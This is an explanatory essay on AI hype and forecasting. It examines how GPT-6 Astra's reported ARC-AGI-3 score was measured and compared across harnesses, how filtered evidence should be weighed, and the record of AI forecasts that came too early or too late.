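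The same report found that employees at more than 90 percent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription. An editor could have written an equally accurate headline about workers adopting AI faster than their employers. Pilots can fail because a tool can't reach a company's data or because nobody changes how the work is done, so even a correct failure rate would have been weak evidence of how close advanced AI was.

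## What did the claim that GPT-6 Astra began the AGI era rest on?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a week the company's president and the head of Nvidia had both said that AGI was here. That month, the model's score of 99.9 percent on a test called ARC-AGI-3 spread without the conditions behind it, as the NANDA report's 95 percent figure had earlier.

### Who said that AGI had arrived?

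Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time". He added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he also called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 7 September, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

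OpenAI was more careful in writing. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and said that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but didn't call it AGI. Brockman had given a hedged opinion at the company's own press event and a personal one in the interview. A headline beginning "OpenAI says" was understandable given the first setting, but it presented an executive's opinion as a company finding. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

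Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition of AGI or a test for it, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The paper is from the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI. Brockman did mention some evidence. He told reporters that Astra's skill at operating a computer was particularly important, and he posted on X that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated". The Next Web's article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says OpenAI declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score". That gives the test more weight than Brockman's recorded remarks do, but the test was the only part of his case in which an outside organisation had compared Astra with people.

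### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player, human or machine, sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games, uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

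Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. That is why the foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, though a typical person doesn't finish them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, sets out the scoring. For each level a machine completes, the foundation divides a human baseline *h* by the machine's number of actions *a*, and squares the result:

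level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If people need 10 actions, a machine that also needs 10 gets 100 percent and one that needs 20 gets 25 percent. One that needs 100 would get 1 percent, but the foundation stops a machine after five times the human number. Later levels count for more. A machine can't make up for unfinished levels by using fewer actions than people on others.

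A model that completed every level but used 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 percent, so the score is not the share of games solved.

The first models did very badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 percent, misidentified one game as the arcade classic Breakout. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18 percent, finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

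### Do new versions move the goalposts?

In 2019 Chollet defined AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, which took people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

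The foundation suspects that models did so well on these tests partly because they had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, even though the foundation's prompt had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test. Even if ARC-AGI-1 was an excellent measure in 2019, it needed replacing by 2026.

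ARC Prize did not move the goalposts, because it had not promised that a pass would count as AGI. Months before Astra came out, the paper called the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target", and the foundation's definition of AGI has stayed much the same since 2019. The series of tests looks more like a research programme, in which each test covers part of the definition until models master it.

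This approach makes it harder to judge how close AGI is, because a low score can show that a system still lacks something, but even a perfect score can't show that AGI has arrived. The foundation also says its official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, and it put "AGI" in the test's name, so it should expect people to read more into a pass.

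### What each harness lets the model remember

The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the Standard harness, the model receives the current picture of the game and an instruction to win. It reasons privately, then writes a reply containing its next action and any notes for later turns. On the next turn it can read that reply but not its private reasoning. If it considered four theories and wrote down only one, it has to come up with the other three again.

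In July, OpenAI reported that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which can remove the start of the game. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 pictures fit, while one level of a public game takes people about 50 actions.

The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning available to it from turn to turn, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the history gets too long, compaction replaces it with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. The adapter gives the model no information about the games.

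The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
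| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra still scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. It did better there with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it reasoned more in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

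OpenAI's draft for journalists gave GPT-6 Astra's ARC Prize score as 98.6 percent, but its published post gave 99.9 percent. Critics treated the change as suspicious, but the draft's figure matches the run at maximum effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort. The difference between the scores may be luck, because ARC Prize scores a single run at each setting.

News reports disagree about who made the adapter. Willison called it OpenAI's custom harness, and Live Science described it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize runs its ARC-AGI-3 evaluations from its own public code, and the adapter uses "provider-designed context-management features". So ARC Prize ran both tests, and OpenAI designed the memory features used in one of them. The policy doesn't specify who wrote the code connecting those features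 to ARC Prize's own code. Any developer who pays for OpenAI's models can switch the features on, but a competitor can't add them to its own model.

### Which score is fairer?

OpenAI had made its case five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 percent on the benchmark's semi-private games. This was puzzling because Sol had beaten a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a video game released after its training data ended. On the public games, OpenAI found that keeping the model's earlier reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT lets them do so. OpenAI argued that a test that discards that reasoning measures the harness as well as the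 model.

ARC Prize wants every model to have the same minimal interface, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better software around it (a "harness"). It also believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. And it had seen how misleading a special harness can be. With a harness built at Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a version of one game, compared with zero without it. On another game, the same model scored zero with or without the harness.

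But the Duke researchers had designed their harness around a few ARC-AGI-3 games, while OpenAI had built its two settings for general use. Chollet accepted this distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but considered general settings fair if all customers can use them and the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost.

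The adapter score is the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago. But comparing Astra with earlier models or other companies' models requires the Standard score, because those models were tested on the Standard harness.

### The comparison that spread

In the table at the end of its launch post, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the adapter and the other two from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with "our responses API harness", but did not say that the others had not. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, since it had shown in July that the same settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games.

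The widely repeated comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 percent used scores from different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 percent, an eightfold rise instead of a nearly thirteenfold one. TNW later admitted that its launch coverage had used the comparison without this caveat. Reporters could have got this right on the first day. Buntz (2026) put the lower score first and explained the higher one in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

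The Decoder had already made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that Sol's 38.3 percent beat Opus 5's 30.2 percent. Sol had played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 had played the semi-private games with the official harness. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, so the public games were probably easier for it.

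Other figures in the launch post changed after publication. Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered metrics, according to TNW. Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any change to a published figure.

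### How others judged the AGI claim

ARC Prize praised Astra but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch post that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and it reported that Astra had proved it wrong. But it pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

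Astra used actions efficiently, but its 99.9 percent run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubted that any score could settle whether Astra is AGI while the term has no stable definition. Her objection applies equally to a confident claim that Astra is not AGI.

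The AGI Society compared Astra's results with older proposed tests for AGI, including Turing's imitation game; the employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs people are paid for; and the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra had not been tested directly on several other proposed abilities. The society also warned against crediting Astra with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a stronger, unreleased model.

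Results on practical work were mixed. By OpenAI's figures, Astra completed 41.4 percent of AutomationBench, a test of multistep business tasks, more than double Sol's 18.1 percent. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most valuable work, and Astra's result was a long way from that. TNW reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis has since replaced that version of the index with one that has harder tasks.

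### What survives the corrections

The table shows the successive records on the semi-private games, all with the Standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The harness changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation rewrote the prompt because GPT and Gemini models were replying with an action and no notes. The new prompt told them explicitly that their notes would carry forward. To save about $40,000, the foundation didn't retest the six earlier models. The new prompt may have helped Sol compared with GPT-5.5, but it can't explain the rise from Sol to Astra, since both came after the change.

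The scoring rule makes the rise look more sudden than it was. A model that takes five times as many actions as a human to finish a level scores 4 percent on it, while one that takes the same number scores 100 percent. Scores below 1 percent hid early signs of progress, such as Opus 4.8 clearing three levels of a game in which Opus 4.7 had not worked out which object it controlled. In July, when the record was still 7.8 percent, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extended the trend and predicted that models would saturate the test by the end of the year.

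Companies may also have trained their models on similar games, since the format was public before the March launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. OpenAI says its two harness settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's training.

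In March the best model could hardly play ARC Prize's 55 test games. In September Astra scored 62.7 percent on them, using the harness that gave it less help. Practice on similar games would make this rise weaker evidence of general ability, but it could not have given Astra the answers. ARC Prize never published the test games, designed them to differ from the public ones, and requires the companies it tests not to keep them.

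## Can a forecaster simply discount the hype?

OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but the score that could fairly be compared with other models' was 62.7. After a few cases like this, a forecaster might decide to believe two-thirds of any score or add five years to any date an executive gives. A fixed correction like that would sometimes make the estimate worse, because companies exaggerate by different amounts and many forecasts of AI have turned out to be too cautious.

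### Evidence that someone chose to release

Filtered evidence is evidence that a judge sees only because someone with an interest in the outcome chose to release it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. He can say only true things but can leave out whatever he likes. Suppose he points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that such stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp is real evidence, but a buyer who raises their estimate for every such sign, and forgets that the arguer picked the signs, can end up believing anything he wants.

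Yudkowsky also gives a simpler case, in which a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. The table gives that chance for three ways of choosing.

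| How the speaker decides what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Chose tosses 4, 6 and 9 before tossing, and reports them however they land | 89% |
| Names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Names every toss that came up heads | 6% |

The speaker says the same true thing in every row. In the last row, it should disappoint anyone hoping for heads, because the other seven tosses must have been tails. A company that reports good scores on three tests may likewise have chosen the tests in advance, picked the best three of many, or had only three good scores to report.

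In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky adds that the buyer's estimate should rise while the arguer is still listing signs and drop when he stops, because the buyer then knows the arguer has no more. Similarly, a launch post that ends without mentioning a widely awaited test should lower a reader's estimate of the system.

### A worked example

The same reasoning works for a company announcement. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company's next model has a 20 percent chance of being a large advance and an 80 percent chance of being a modest one. Suppose also that the company would have a 95 percent chance of announcing a large advance triumphantly, and a 60 percent chance of doing the same for a modest one. The company then makes a triumphant announcement.

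Out of 1,000 launches like this, about 200 would be large advances, and the company would announce 190 of them triumphantly. The other 800 would be modest, and it would announce 480 of those triumphantly. So 190 of the 670 triumphant announcements, or 28 percent, would follow a large advance. After a triumphant announcement, the forecaster should therefore raise the probability of a large advance from 20 percent to 28 percent.

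The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the announcement after a large advance divided by its probability after a modest one, here 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58. Multiplying the odds of a large advance before the news (20 to 80, or 0.25) by 1.58 gives odds of about 0.40, which is again a probability of 28 percent.

When a company celebrates nearly everything, a muted launch is much more informative than a celebrated one. Only 10 of the 330 muted launches follow a large advance, so seeing one should lower the estimated chance of a large advance from 20 percent to 3 percent.

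Now suppose the forecaster reads about the triumphant announcement in five newspapers and treats each story as separate evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.58 five times raises them about tenfold, which brings the estimate to 71 percent. This is a mistake, because all five stories come from the same announcement, and the reporters would have written them about a modest advance too. A sixth story by someone who had tested the model independently would count as separate evidence.

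### Why a fixed discount fails

The 28 percent depends on how readily the company celebrates a modest advance. The next table changes only that number.

| Chance of a triumphant announcement after a modest advance | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the advance is large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.5 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 20% |

A loud announcement is strong evidence of a large advance if the company announces modest advances much more quietly, but it is no evidence if the company announces both equally loudly. Outsiders rarely know which practice a company follows, and the company can change it when it needs money, hires a new press officer or fears a lawsuit.

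A forecaster who set a discount for OpenAI's mathematics claims after its false claim about Erdős problems in October 2025 would have discounted its 2026 proofs too heavily. Most of those proofs have fared far better under checking.

A fixed discount would also favor companies that exaggerate. If readers cut every claim by a third, a company that reports its results accurately would look a third worse than it is and would have a reason to start exaggerating. Readers would then need a larger discount.

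### Can readers make companies disclose?

Readers wouldn't need to discount companies' claims if companies had to reveal their bad results. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom shows when such disclosure can happen without a law requiring it. His example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can hide data but can't falsify it, and the buyer can tell when he is hiding something. The buyer's best policy is to assume that anything hidden is very bad, so the salesman does best to hide nothing that matters.

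Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 10. Sellers whose product is a 10 will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 9 at best, so sellers with a 9 gain by speaking up too. The same reasoning then applies to sellers with an 8, and so on down. Harbaugh and To (2005) call this the standard "unraveling" result, in which sellers disclose even bad news so that buyers don't suspect worse.

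Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the best ones, so the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the weakest reported. If a company lists six benchmark results out of forty and the weakest is a narrow win over a competitor, a reader should expect the other 34 to be narrow wins at best. This assumes the results are comparable, which benchmark scores often aren't, but it is a better starting point than assuming the other 34 are as good as the six on average.

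These results depend on the buyer knowing how much data the salesman has. Milgrom mentions but doesn't explore the case in which the buyer doesn't know, which is the usual case in AI. If a company doesn't report a score, the model may have done badly, or the company may never have run the test. Readers can't tell which, so silence hurts the company much less than it would if they knew the test had been run. For the same reason, it helped to learn that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 mathematics problems. Readers could then compare the successes with the attempts.

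A suspicious reader can also go too far. Yudkowsky warns against the reply "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it", which could be used to dismiss any unwelcome fact. Someone who already follows the debate, and knows the best arguments on their own side, has no reason to suppose that the other side is hiding new ones, and the facts it presents still count. Suspicion is more useful to someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side, a problem courts deal with by hearing both.

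The economist Robin Hanson commented under the essay that we really want to know which filters are typical in each area of life. AI Impacts has tried to find this out for forecasts of human-level AI.

### Why public forecasts may lean early

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why people hear more early forecasts than late ones. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer books with more worrying forecasts. People also tend to say what they think others don't believe, though this should encourage very late forecasts as well as very early ones.

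Record-keeping can add to the bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. One collection of predictions recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't look like a date. Similarly, if ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, but those who expect it later may not.

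These problems should affect surveys less, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and they answer anonymously. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements and estimated, very roughly, that publicity makes the median forecast too early by less than a decade.

Its other argument is that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to go into AI research, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that AGI researchers' median forecasts were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, whose forecasts were several decades earlier than those of people outside the field. It concludes that forecasts are probably too early "by roughly decades". Surveys don't remove this bias, because most of them sample the same researchers.

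The larger estimate is the weaker one. AI Impacts admits that AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, and that the gaps between the groups are probably an upper limit on the bias. The samples were small, with only 41 public statements since 2000. Nobody could check the dates against the actual arrival of human-level AI, so the comparison shows that the groups disagree but not which is closest.

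### Is AI always twenty years away?

An old complaint about AI forecasters is that they always put human-level AI about twenty years ahead, near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 95 predictions from the 1950s onwards. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions the paper classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33.

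They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. The theory fit the predictions poorly, as only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. People improve at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, but an AI researcher may go a whole career without finding out. Many forecasters also assumed that faster computers would be enough to produce human-level AI. Managers can often estimate how long a known job will take, but if human-level AI needs a new idea, nobody knows when someone will have it.

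The most striking claim in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the supposed divide. Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was a mistake.

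Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' fields. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
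| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but most groups favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. The groups also differ in the way one would expect from AI Impacts' selection argument.

Another weakness of the database is that it counts a whole survey as one prediction. In the 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed about ten times as many people as had made the period's best-known public predictions. Most respondents apparently thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Herbert Simon's famous promises may therefore have been much more typical of what newspapers printed about AI than of what computer scientists believed.

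### The argument over "The AI Timelines Scam"

In her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people in and around AI were under pressure to say that AGI was near, because short timelines attract money and attention. To show how far this had gone, she cited a survey in which 73 percent of technology executives expected the "singularity", a point at which machines far surpass people, within ten years. She also objected to people keeping their reasons for short timelines secret on safety grounds, because nobody else could check those reasons.

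The blogger Scott Alexander disliked the word "scam" because it suggests deliberate fraud, and Taylor was mostly describing sincere people with biases. He also said that most people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, so business motives didn't explain their views. His main objection was that someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressure towards long timelines, in which case neither essay should change anyone's mind. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying.

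Other readers described some of that opposite pressure. Researchers who remembered the AI winters feared that hype would cost the field its funding, and they considered long timelines the scientifically respectable view. Several of the field's best-known researchers had said publicly that AGI was far off. Another reader added that universities and think tanks also have a reason to exaggerate, because they sell advice about new dangers.

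As a compromise on secrecy, one reply suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities, say how much they rely on reasons they can't share, and explain their other reasons. Readers still couldn't check the secret reasons, but they could see how much of the forecast depends on trust.

A reader who had worried in 2019 about an inevitable crash in public opinion wrote six years later that they had badly underestimated AI's practical and economic effects, and that the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their motives. This shows that someone could correctly identify a motive to exaggerate and still draw the wrong conclusion about progress, though it doesn't refute Taylor's account of the pressures.

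### Forecasts that were too early

Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Another company, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so the technology was possible, but expanding it from city to city took years.

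Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Programs did become good at finding particular conditions on scans, but the New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since Hinton's forecast. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and talk to patients, so a program that matched them at reading scans would still do only part of their job.

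Executives made similar forecasts about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers started giving agents longer tasks, but by December it would have been hard to show such a change across companies generally.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. This wasn't true of programmers in general by September. In October he said it was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He had never specified whose code he meant, and most listeners in March had understood a broader claim.

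Even so, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of many of their critics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of several groups of forecasters by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls the leaders "too optimistic" but also counts them among the most accurate about recent progress. It says AGI will probably arrive later than they expect, though perhaps only by a few years.

### Forecasts that were too late

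Expert forecasts were about eight years too late for Go, and they were too late again for language models. The 80,000 Hours review notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although models could arguably do it already.

Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, did no better on some questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them and AI experts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared their answers with what had happened by then, and also reported that AI had crossed a biosecurity threshold years ahead of forecasts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a later inaccurate forecast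 by its expert panel, about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming contest problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
| When will AI match top virologists at solving laboratory problems? | 2030 | Early 2025 |
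| What will the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) be? | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |

The best model had solved none of the hard LiveCodeBench problems in mid-2025, so the panel's forecast of 14 percent by the end of 2030 may have seemed bold. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score about five years early.

The panel of 339 experts was also cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent in the first year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within about the first year. Events with a 6 percent chance do happen, and mathematicians dispute whether the result answers the prize question,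 but the panel clearly hadn't expected anything so soon.

A newer set of answers seems to assume a sudden slowdown. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes with a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the horizon for 80 percent success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. On the experts' forecasts, the horizon would more than double within the year, then take three or four years to slightly more than double again. Progress could slow down this much, but a forecaster who expects it to should be able to explain why.

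Other forecasts of test scores have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey about five benchmarks. The median forecasts were about right for advanced mathematics and AI research tasks, and fairly close for programming and operating a computer, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The reviewer guessed from respondents' reasons that some had relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

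The institutes that collect forecasts also choose which results to emphasise. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that, on the question of when AI would beat human forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of one survey told "a very different story" from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer too.

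### Does the bias have a stable sign?

These forecasts are biased in different directions. Executives' forecasts about cars, jobs and companies were mostly too early. Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of test scores were often too late, and sometimes about right. Adding five years to every date would have improved Musk's forecasts but worsened the experts' forecast about simple Python code.

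The direction of forecasters' revisions has also changed over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have published several dates for AGI. They generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 only one of them did, while others moved theirs later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The forecasting group AI Futures then moved its own dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Any of these forecasters who had known which way they would move next could have changed their dates immediately.

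Forecasts of test scores and of effects in the world go wrong in different ways. A test score depends mainly on the model and on how hard companies work to raise it. They can work very hard on a famous test, so a score may beat the forecast without an equal gain in general ability. Effects in the world also depend on laws, insurance, customers' habits and the parts of a job that nobody thought to test. An executive who has just seen a model do something remarkable can easily overlook those obstacles. Academics can easily underestimate the next models because they know how badly last year's did.

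We can't tell from the record how much of the difference is due to the type of question, because the forecasters differ too. Most of the forecasts that were too early came from people with something to sell, and most of those that were too late came from panels without an obvious commercial interest. These are also the misses people remember, not a random sample of all forecasts.

A better comparison would use the same people's forecasts of both AI test scores and real-world adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose LiveCodeBench forecast was far too low, also gave a median forecast that autonomous vehicles will have 7.3 percent of the ride-hailing market in 2027. The superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives 2.2 percent, because he extended the recent growth rate and worried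 that an accident might bring new restrictions. If his forecast proves closer, the same panel will have underestimated AI's progress on a test but overestimated the adoption of autonomous vehicles.

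## How have experts responded to the gap between claims and results?

Forecasting panels have predicted some developments too early and others too late, so experts who object to hype can't just ask people to trust experts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body for AI researchers, included a chapter on how to challenge exaggerated claims in its March 2025 report on where the field is heading. Twenty-five researchers conducted the study and 475 people answered its survey, according to Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?*.

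Brooks, who chaired the chapter, reports that 79 percent of those who answered disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matches reality, and that 74 percent thought hype drives the direction of research. He adds that hype also misleads people in other fields. For example, social scientists studied what displaced truck drivers could do next because they believed forecasts about self-driving trucks that turned out to be wildly optimistic.

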